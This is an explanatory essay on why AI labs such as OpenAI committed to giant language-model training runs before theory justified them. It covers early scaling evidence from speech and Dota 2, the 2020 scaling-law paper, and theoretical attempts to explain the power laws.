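# How AI labs decided to commit to giant training runs before theory justified them

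## What a giant training run commits, and what could justify it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next in a passage, and by picking one piece after another it can answer a question or write software. Companies train these models by running them over an enormous body of text and adjusting them step by step to improve their predictions. Between 2019 and 2022 a few companies, chiefly OpenAI and Google, put large shares of their computing power into single training runs, each much larger than the ones before. At the time, nobody could explain why models kept improving as they grew, or say what the new ones would be able to do. Labs have kept making such bets at rising prices. OpenAI's total computing bill, which includes the cost of serving users, went from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected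 $50 billion in 2026, according to court testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, reported in Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), a Chinese wire report.

A model reads text as tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. The OpenAI experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the usual measure of its size. At each step of training, the model predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text. The software compares those predictions with the actual text, works out which small change to each parameter would have made the right tokens more probable, and makes those changes before moving to the next batch. A training run is one continuous series of these steps. The first and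 traditionally largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns only to predict text. In later stages, such as reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good outcomes instead. The big decisions of 2019–2022 were about pre-training.

Pre-training lowers the loss, which is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. The error for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Loss can never reach zero on ordinary writing, because what people write is not fully predictable. Nobody buys a model for its loss, so a lab that spends heavily to lower it is hoping that better prediction will bring better translation or better programming.

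### The arithmetic of a run

Compute is the total arithmetic that a run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from simple counting. To make a prediction, the chips use each parameter once per token, with one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice that, which adds 4. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

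6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, calculated from an unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need almost ten years to do that many. The team also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. By the paper's figures, the GPT-3 run took about seven times as much compute as the seven smaller runs combined.

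The rule is approximate because it leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. Brown and colleagues put that computation at less than 10% of the total for most models of the time. The rule also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Google's T5 uses only half of them, so Brown and colleagues multiplied by 3 instead of 6. Many newer models use an even smaller fraction of their parameters for each token. Labs often publish neither the parameter count nor the token count, in which case outsiders estimate the total computation from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the two methods.

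### Why the decision comes early

A lab has to settle most of this before the first step. The number of parameters normally stays the same throughout a run, and by the rule above, doubling it on a fixed budget halves the number of tokens. The lab has to guess in advance which split is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for the budget. It also has to choose the length of the run in advance. Brown and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how large each correction is, over the first 260 billion tokens. If engineers stop a run halfway through such a schedule, they usually get a worse model than if they had planned for a shorter run.

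A very large run can also occupy thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months, and a lab cannot borrow that many from day to day. European legislators relied on this in *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act. They wrote that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a developer can know before a run ends whether it will cross a legal compute threshold.

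While a giant run occupies the chips, other projects wait. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later worked on language models at Google, said in a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, that Google's researchers bought chip time with internal credits. Anyone who wanted a giant job had to persuade "like 19 or 20" colleagues to give up their own work. A large run therefore prevents some other research, which no account of the run will list.

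The damage from a failure depends on what went wrong. Engineers save copies of the model during training, so a broken machine may set them back by hours. A mistake in the data or the design is worse, because they can discover it after using most of the compute. The GPT-3 team tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in its planned tests. A bug left some in, and the team wrote that the cost of training made it infeasible to retrain the model. They dropped or flagged the affected tests and kept the model. The bug damaged the measurements more than the model. A lab could also complete a run without trouble and find that the model is barely better than one a tenth of its size. It would have learned something useful about where the trend ends, but it could not get the months back.

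A lab doesn't have to spend everything it commits to a training run. It can stop a run that is going badly and give the remaining chip time to someone else, provided that somebody is watching the right numbers and has the authority to stop it.

### Conviction, regularity and theory

One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared work on the scale of GPT-3 to large particle-accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. The comparison is fair for the labour involved, but not for the reasons to build. The physicists behind the Large Hadron Collider had theoretical grounds to expect that either the Higgs particle or something in its place had to appear within the machine's reach, while OpenAI had no comparable theory for GPT-3.

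A researcher's conviction is the weakest reason a lab can have for a giant training run. Someone who has watched many models improve with size comes to believe that the next one will too. Luan credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with a "constant beating of the drum" for a future full of data centres, and says that he and his colleagues "had conviction in that" before results made the direction clear. Conviction can rest on real experience, and some of it turned out to be right. But a lab can't use it to predict how much better a model ten times larger will be, so almost any outcome short of disaster can seem to confirm it. Conviction also looks more reliable in hindsight than it was, because few people give interviews about hunches that failed.

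A scaling law is a firmer justification. To find one, researchers train many small models, plot the loss against size, data or compute, and fit a curve through the points. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as neither data nor compute held the model back. That is a forecast others can test and find wrong, but it is hard to know how far to extend it. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times that size. They wrote that without a theory, it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances" their scaling laws "can be trusted".

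Even a curve that fits the data well can lead a lab to a poor choice. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, fitted new curves in the Chinchilla study and concluded that labs should put much more of a given budget into tokens and less into parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan's group had left out the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while the Chinchilla group had included them. Both groups had found smooth curves, but a lab that followed Kaplan's trained a larger model than it needed.

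A theory would explain why the curve holds and where it stops. Kaplan and colleagues likened their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. People used gas laws successfully before they understood them. Once physicists understood how the molecules behaved, they could also predict when the law would fail, for instance in a gas so dense that the molecules attract one another noticeably. Language models still lack an agreed theory of that kind. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the curve to two measurable properties of language when data is the bottleneck. Other researchers trace the curve to the very uneven frequencies of words or skills in the data, but Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) got similar curves from artificial data without that pattern. All of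 this work concerns loss, and even a complete theory of loss would not explain which abilities appear at which level of loss.

It can still be reasonable to act on a regularity, or even on a conviction, depending on the size of the bet. A hunch is reason enough to use a few chips for an afternoon, and most research starts that way. To judge a run that takes up much of a lab's computing power, one would want to know what evidence the lab had when it committed and what it stood to lose in money, chip time and delayed projects. One would also want to know who decided, and in particular whether anyone who did not already share the conviction had to agree. That is usually the hardest part to learn from public sources.

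### What the public record can show

The labs' own papers are the best source for quantities such as parameters, tokens, compute and test results, and other researchers can check some of these against each other, as with the calculation for GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper also credits people by task. It says Dario Amodei "designed and led the research" and that Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish first predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and it thanks Luan for "initial support in scaling up this project". The credits do not record who approved the compute, or what that person turned down to make room for it. Labs also write papers after the fact, and mostly about runs that worked. An introduction that presents a run as the test of a hypothesis may describe the original plan accurately or make it seem neater than it was.

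Interviews cover some of what the papers leave out, such as rivalry and worry. Luan recalled waking up stressed every day during the scaling of GPT-3 because he assumed that Google would get there first. His interview is useful evidence of the mood at OpenAI but weaker evidence of why OpenAI won. He credited "big swings" and focus, and said in the same conversation that he had spent much of his time there pushing for exactly that. By then he ran Adept, which competed with both of his former employers. He also did not quite remember whether his time at OpenAI had overlapped with GPT-1.

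Testifying under oath makes a false statement riskier and exposes the witness to cross-examination. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought several of the company's founders to the stand. Brockman testified about the program that OpenAI had trained years earlier to play the video game Dota 2. Lawler and Lopatto (2026), in The Verge, quote him as saying that every week the researchers had twice the processor cores "and the AI got 2x better". He gave no measure of "better" in that passage, and he was speaking nearly a decade after the event. By his own testimony, he also held a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, so he had a strong interest in its reputation (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The judge remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe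 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026). They sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The dispute was about OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit, so neither side had much reason to test what a witness said about compute.

The lawsuit did make documents from the time public, including private notes Brockman wrote in 2017, which the judge quoted in the order sending the case to trial (Fortune, 2026). Notes like these are more valuable than anything their writer says later because they are free of hindsight. But the parties choose which pages to file. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's journal, and OpenAI had its own reasons for preferring other passages.

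Reporters can reach people who lost an argument inside a company and would never write a paper about it. Karen Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees for *Empire of AI* and used internal memos and messages, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review in The Nation (Deck, 2025). OpenAI withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters, so the book relies more on people who were willing to talk without the company's approval. Readers cannot inspect most of the documents. Technical claims also tend to become less accurate when retold. Deck writes that more data, compute and parameters will "proportionally improve" a model, whereas Kaplan and colleagues stress diminishing returns. In their fit, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

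Engineers' logs from a run are better than any of these sources for establishing dates and what people knew at a given moment, because the engineers wrote the entries before they knew how the run would end. But labs have released very few logs, and the logs begin only once the chips are running, after someone has approved the run.

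## 2014–2018: Early signs that more compute kept helping

The people who backed GPT-3 had come to expect scale to improve results years earlier, while working in other fields. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research, learned this in speech recognition. He had a background in physics and biology and joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014, according to a profile in the newsletter Big Technology (2025). Baidu had given the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng a $100 million budget, and his group had plenty of recorded speech and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training.

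### Speech recognition at Baidu

Amodei's job was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he began with the simplest experiments. When he added layers to the network, trained it for longer or gave it new data, he saw "very consistent patterns". He didn't know that this was unusual. He said he only had to reduce the error, whereas a postdoctoral researcher has to come up with an idea that looks clever and new.

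In December 2015, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues published *Deep Speech 2*, for which they trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of their transcribed English recordings. The word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong, was 29.2% with 120 hours of speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. They described this as a power law in which ten times the data cuts the error by about 40%, and expected more data to keep helping. But the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53% and the second by 39%, so the returns were already shrinking. In a separate test, increasing the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error from 10.6% to 7.8%.

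The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Amodei's name coming first doesn't show who ran these tests. The tests carried little risk, since training one model took three to five days on 8 or 16 GPUs. GPT-3 would later need more than ten thousand times as much compute.

At first Amodei assumed that the pattern was specific to speech. He told Patel that Ilya Sutskever helped change his mind. When they met shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn". The remark included no measurements, but it persuaded Amodei that he had seen one case of a general pattern. When the Baidu team broke up, he went to Google for ten months, and in 2016 he joined OpenAI.

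### The same curve in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested how general the pattern was across machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Several of them had worked on Deep Speech 2 with Amodei, who had left by then and was not an author.

In each field they took a leading model design and a large dataset, shuffled the data, and cut it into samples that roughly doubled in size. On each sample they trained versions of the model in different sizes and kept the one that made the fewest errors on data they had held back. The model had to grow with the data because a network of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more of it. In their speech tests, a network with 6 million parameters stopped improving at about 860 hours of audio. The 68-million-parameter network of 2015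 may have been nearing its own limit at 12,000 hours, which would explain the shrinking returns. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time in total.

In every field the results fell close to a power law:

error ≈ α × (amount of data)^β

Here α depends on the task and the model, and β, a negative number, sets how quickly the error falls. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. The table lists the measured exponents, and the last column shows how much more data it would take to halve the error, calculated from each exponent.

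| Task | Error measured | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong labels | −0.309 | about 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translation, German to English | wrong tokens | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language modelling by character | loss | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Language modelling by word | loss | −0.066 | about 36,000 times |

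The last column is useful only for comparing slopes, because the errors are of different kinds and a language model's loss has a floor that may lie above half its present value. The slope also depends on how error is measured within a single field. For images, the exponent went from −0.309 to −0.488 when the team counted an image as wrong only if the right label was missing from the model's five best guesses. Language still came out worst, and Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data" to become significantly more accurate. Someone using these slopes alone to choose which field to scale up would have picked images or speech.

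Better designs didn't change the slopes. Two different kinds of network for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, and making one of them deeper shifted its whole curve without changing the slope. A better design therefore gave a one-time gain, while more data and larger models kept helping. The models could also grow more slowly than the data. For predicting words, ten times the data required about five times the parameters.

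The team admitted it could not explain the exponents. Theory predicted −0.5 or −1. The −0.5 follows the same arithmetic as estimating a coin's bias, where halving the error takes four times as many tosses. Real tasks gave values between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation, the team tried to match the theorists' assumptions by holding the model's size fixed, and got −0.36 and −0.30, which were closer to theory but still short of −0.5. It suspected that the exponent depends on the structure of the problem, in which case a lab can find it only by measuring. The team also expected every curve to flatten eventually, at an error that more data cannot reduce, but it had not reached that point on any real task.

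Theorists later explained the power law rigorously, but not why the error levels off, according to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021). But when Patel asked in 2023 why scaling works, Amodei answered that "we still don't know".

The Baidu team also advised treating results worse than the curve as a sign of poor settings. When their own language models fell short of it on larger samples, they retuned the training, which usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible because larger models are harder to train, but a researcher who responds this way every time will be slow to notice when a trend has ended.

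### Dota 2

At OpenAI, the most persuasive early evidence that more compute kept helping came from Dota 2, a video game in which professionals battle in teams of five. OpenAI trained its bot by reinforcement learning over a great many games. Brockman testified in 2026 that Jakub Pachocki, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, trained the first bot on 16 processor cores. He said the team then kept doubling the number of cores every week, "thinking this would peter out, but it never did", as Lawler and Lopatto quote him. Taken literally, that rate would bring the total past 130,000 cores in thirteen weeks, so he can only have meant a few months.

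In August 2017 the bot beat a top professional in a one-on-one match at a tournament in Seattle. Reports of the trial sometimes overstate this win. Miller (2026), writing for the news service MLex, describes a victory over the world champions, but OpenAI's five-player system did not beat the world champions until April 2019.

The extra cores mostly ran extra copies of the game, so the bot got more experience as well as more computation. This is good evidence that one simple method can keep improving over a wide range of compute without new ideas. But Dota has a clear winner, and a lab can get more practice games by paying for more computers, which it can't do for good human writing.

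Amodei told Patel that he saw the same pattern in Dota and in robotics. Many people took the slow progress in robotics as a counterexample. He thought the field had too little data, and that within the limits of that data, models improved as they did elsewhere. He may well have been right, but if a lack of data can excuse any failure, it is hard to say what result would count against scaling.

### Why language became the candidate

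Text solved the shortage of data. A model that learns to predict the next word needs no transcripts or labels, because the text already contains that word. The task also requires many different skills. Amodei gave the example of continuing "two plus two equals", which requires the model to do a sum. In another of his examples, Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing. To predict what Mary thinks, the model has to keep track of what she knows.

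Amodei held this view in the abstract until he saw GPT-1, which Alec Radford developed at OpenAI and the company released in June 2018. It was a transformer, a design Google researchers had introduced the year before, which was faster to train and easier to enlarge than its predecessors. Radford's team pre-trained the model and then fine-tuned it, training it a little further on examples of a particular task, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. One model could serve for many tasks with small adjustments, and Amodei concluded that a good language model was "sort of halfway to everywhere".

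The Baidu curves for language had measured only loss. GPT-1 gave OpenAI a reason to think that a model good at predicting text would be useful for other things, but a single model couldn't establish a trend. GPT-1's training text was also narrow. In a 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled that it was about a billion words, mostly literary, and said that what the model learned from it did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI used a much broader selection of text from the web.

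The existing curves also did not cover transformers. Hestness and colleagues had found that a model's design hardly affected the slope, but their language models were recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one piece at a time. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he would expect the older networks to have a different slope.

### The "Big Blob of Compute" document

Amodei set out his view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Outsiders know it only from his later descriptions. He told Patel that clever new methods matter very little, and that he thinks he listed seven things that do:

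1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal by reinforcement learning
6. and 7. two technical conditions, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training doesn't break down

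He dates the document to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 "had just come out", which would put it in mid-2018. He may have been thinking of GPT-1's results inside OpenAI before the release, or he may be off by a year. If he wrote it in 2017, he was extending a lesson from speech and games to language, whereas by mid-2018 he would partly have been describing something OpenAI had already seen.

As Amodei recalls it, the document was about AI in general, including robotics and game-playing, and he mentions no numbers from it. A manager could have used it to decide what kind of work to fund, but not to forecast a result. Amodei says he has seen little since then that contradicts it, but this is weak evidence because his seven factors cover most of what goes into a training run. He was more likely to be wrong about what he left out, above all the design of the network.

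Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Yet people who agreed that compute mattered could still disagree about how to use it, and Patel, who has also interviewed Sutton, describes him as a sceptic about language models. In Patel's paraphrase, a system that learned as people do would not need so much data and so many specially built training tasks.

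### How compute changed OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. According to its own timeline, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute. In an earlier post, OpenAI put the need at billions per year. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

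The founders' two main arguments for such sums were Dota and the human brain. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report on AM 870 The Answer's site, quotes Sutskever's testimony to the jury that year: "To make progress in AI, you need a big computer." His reason was that the brain is itself a big computer, with a hundred trillion connections. In a July 2017 email, he had estimated that the hardware for human-level AI would cost less than $10 billion. The brain comparison suggests how large a machine might have to be, but it gives no reason to think that a network of that size would learn what a brain learns, or that each step toward that size would be worthwhile.

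Accounts differ on the order of events that led to talks about a for-profit OpenAI. By OpenAI's timeline, the founders and Musk agreed on a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, after the realisation about compute. Altman testified that Musk wanted "way more capital" immediately after the Dota win, and Sutskever testified that the win began the discussion of a for-profit. Lawler and Lopatto date the first proposal, an equal split of shares among Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, to August, the month of the match. Both accounts could be true if the founders already believed in compute and the win prompted them to act. But OpenAI published its timeline during the lawsuit and had a reason to show Musk agreeing early.

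Musk rejected the equal split. According to OpenAI, he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive, and the others refused. Altman testified that Musk also pushed for a merger with Tesla, his car company (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). By Brockman's account, Musk stopped his quarterly donations during the negotiations, although the nonprofit depended heavily on him. He left the board in 2018. In an email that year, he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

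Compute may not have been the only motive for creating a for-profit. Brockman wrote in his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", Bloomberg Law reported. In another entry, quoted by Local News Matters, he expected "a very nasty fight" over a for-profit. He also wrote that Musk could correctly say the others had not been honest with him about still wanting one. OpenAI has complained that the entries were cherry-picked, but even so, they make it hard to explain the change by technical need alone.

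In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. It could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested a few months later.

At the trial, both sides accepted that OpenAI had needed far more money for compute. Because opponents agreed on this, it is credible that the founders believed it in 2017. The negotiations did little to test whether they had good grounds, because all four men involved shared the belief and argued about control instead. They were looking for billions of dollars almost a year before GPT-1 came out, so OpenAI had committed itself to compute before it had a strong case for using it on language.

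### How much the evidence said about language

Many people had doubts at the time. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims before the company invested. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's claim that Musk called an early language model "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet could do a better job". Brockman is Musk's opponent in court, but his claim isn't implausible, since even a sympathetic account in Big Technology describes GPT-1's text as often broken.

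Speech and games were an uncertain guide to language, partly because researchers measured different things. In speech recognition they plotted word or character errors, and in Dota they could see whether the bot won. Both measured performance on the task itself, so if the trend continued, the product would get better. A curve for language predicts loss, and only GPT-1 offered much reason to expect that other abilities would improve as loss fell.

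The Baidu team's curves were impressively straight within the range they tested, but nobody could say how far beyond it they would stay that way. The team's word models learned from at most 40% of a billion-word dataset, and GPT-3 would train on several hundred times as much text. Their largest speech model had 193 million parameters, about one nine-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

The best argument for language was that the web had an enormous amount of text, which a lab needs when the slope is shallow. Speech recognisers, by contrast, needed transcripts, and Baidu's 12,000 hours was already an unusually large collection. Amodei also said that he had tried scaling on many problems between 2014 and 2017 and seen the same thing "over and over again". That would be strong evidence if he had published the full list, including any failures.

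In 2018 this evidence was enough to justify training a larger language model, GPT-2, on broader text, at a price OpenAI could afford to lose. But it was too little to predict what a model more than a thousand times the size of GPT-1 would do. Amodei told Patel that even in 2019, when he first saw the scaling in language models, he "wasn't sure" and put the odds at about 50%.

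## 2020: The scaling-law paper and what it did not explain

On 23 January 2020, four months before presenting GPT-3, OpenAI published a study by Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei. It gave a formula for how much a larger training run should lower the loss. The study was probably the strongest published evidence that a much bigger language model would predict text better, but its ten authors admitted that they could not explain why.

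### What the team trained

The models were transformers ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages whose links on Reddit had earned at least three points. A standard run took 250,000 steps of roughly half a million tokens each. To study the effect of data alone, Kaplan and colleagues kept the model the same and trained it on smaller and smaller portions of the text, down to 22 million tokens, ending each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

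When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

loss = (constant / resource)^exponent

The last two columns of this table follow from the measured exponents.

| Scarce resource | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% of before | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 80% | about 1,500 times |
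| Compute | 0.050 | 89% | about 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because it has to pay for both extra parameters and extra tokens.

The team also varied the network's shape while keeping its size fixed. Wide, shallow networks and narrow, deep ones differed in loss by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. As the models grew, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on the web text. Both results made a giant run less risky, since a lab was unlikely to ruin one by choosing the wrong depth or to end up with a model that could predict only web pages popular on Reddit.

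Other settings did not carry over so easily to larger models. The team's rule lowers the learning rate as the model grows, and above about 12 billion parameters it gives a negative value. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so its engineers needed another rule.

The paper's most influential advice was to spend a larger compute budget mostly on a bigger model. The compute-optimal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as many tokens. It should also stop training early, at a loss about 10% above the model's eventual level, whereas researchers usually trained until they were within about 2%. By the team's calculation, stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, because larger models learned more from each token. "Big models may be more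 important than big data," they wrote. The Baidu team had found the opposite, that data should grow faster than the model, and the Chinchilla study later moved the recommended split back toward data.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

The formula for compute is

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / compute)^0.050

with compute in petaflop/s-days (PF-days). One PF-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A well-planned run of 1 PF-day should reach a loss of 2.66, which means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 7%. With 100 PF-days, the loss becomes

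2.66 × 100^−0.05 = 2.66 × 0.79 = 2.11

and the probability rises to about 12%. A hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.79 wherever it starts. GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.8 and a probability of about 17%. The formula assumes very small batches, and a practical run needs about twice the compute, but a factor of two changes the loss by only 3%.

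A lab could use this forecast to check whether a run was going well, but not to find out what the finished model would be able to do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises its probability of getting such answers right from 10% to 99%. It has more or less learned arithmetic, yet its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss could differ by nearly a hundred times as much, about 0.02, between two runs that differed only in their random starting point, so even a forecast accurate to two decimal places would not show whether the model would learn to add.

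The team saw this problem and compared it to economic growth, which looks smooth in total but doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that when he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 it was very hard to tell when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to knowing the average weather without knowing the weather on a given day.

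### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves bending, but they knew the curves had to bend somewhere, since under their formulas the loss could fall to zero. They also found that two of their own laws could not both hold indefinitely.

If a lab follows the paper's advice, its training data grows roughly as compute to the power 0.26. But to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text instead of general patterns, the data would have to grow as compute to the power 0.54. The model eventually runs short of data, and from then on the loss can fall no faster than roughly as compute to the power −0.03, the rate given by the data law. The compute law gives a faster rate, with an exponent of −0.05, so at some budget it predicts a lower loss than the data could support.

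The team put that point at about 10,000 PF-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7, and expected the laws to fail at or before it. Small errors in the exponents shift the crossing a lot, so the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

The paper describes the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away", which was fair for the models in the study. A standard run of the largest one took about 14 PF-days, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Four months after the paper appeared, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had used about 3,640 PF-days. That was more than a third of the compute estimated for the crossing, and within the paper's range for it. Based on the paper's figures, nobody could rule out that the curve would flatten before GPT-3 finished training.

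The team also conjectured that the crossing might mark the best performance a transformer could reach, where it had extracted all the reliable information in language. If that had been right, GPT-3 would have been one of the last models worth enlarging. But the contradiction arose only because the recommended runs used so little data. A lab that increases tokens as fast as parameters, as the Chinchilla study recommended, does not run into the contradiction at that point. The laws' predicted breakdown therefore resulted partly from the paper's advice on how to allocate compute, and is weaker evidence about language than the team hoped.

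### Explanations from geometry

In an appendix to the paper, the team wrote that it had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of its laws, and described the laws for model size and compute as "especially mysterious". Three years later Amodei told Patel that scaling was still "almost entirely an empirical fact", though he offered a guess that he described as hand-waving. Language, he suggested, has a few common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, and each tenfold increase in scale captures a bit more of the tail. He could not explain why the improvement was so smooth.

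He also mentioned an idea of Jared Kaplan's. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the assumption that only some number d of independent features of a passage matter for predicting what comes next. Each passage is then a point in a d-dimensional space, the data manifold. The network cuts this space into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. The argument has three steps:

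1. A network with N parameters can manage about N regions, so the width of each region shrinks as N^(−1/d).
2. If the network fits a straight-line approximation within each region, its error shrinks with the square of the width.
3. The loss behaves like the square of the error, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the width, or N^(−4/d).

The exponent should therefore be about 4/d. To test this, Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the students, and the estimates were very close to 4 divided by the exponent. A simple image classifier also fitted the prediction well.

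The theory fitted language models poorly. Under the theory, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the dimension measured in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was more than 90. This does not refute the theory, which gives only a minimum exponent when the data has extra structure, but it would have led to a poor forecast. A lab that started from 90 dimensions would have expected a tenfold larger model to cut the loss by about 10%, while the measured exponent gives 16%. The method of measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

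The theory better explains why the curve is so long. In 53 dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) times as many parameters. The width changes only slightly across any range of sizes a lab could build, so one would expect a smooth trend over many orders of magnitude. The trend could still end when the only remaining error comes from the randomness of language, or when further progress requires dimensions that smaller models could ignore. Sharma and Kaplan discuss both possibilities but do not say where either would occur for text. Their paper appeared in April 2020, a month before OpenAI presented GPT-3. That is late to have influenced the decision to train the model, although Kaplan may have discussed the idea at OpenAI earlier.

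Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) and asked what happens when one resource stays fixed. If a lab trains a model of fixed size on more and more data, the model approaches the best result possible at that size. The remaining gap comes from chance differences between data samples and shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, an exponent of 1. They called this variance-limited scaling. If the model is so large that its size is no obstacle, more data instead lets it divide the manifold more finely. This is resolution-limited scaling, in which the exponent is smaller and depends on the data.

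An exponent of 1 means that the model's error is falling quickly toward a floor and that the lab should enlarge the model. The slow curves that labs follow over many orders of magnitude are resolution-limited. The distinction also helps explain why the Baidu team's exponents for translation came closer to theory when the team held the model's size fixed.

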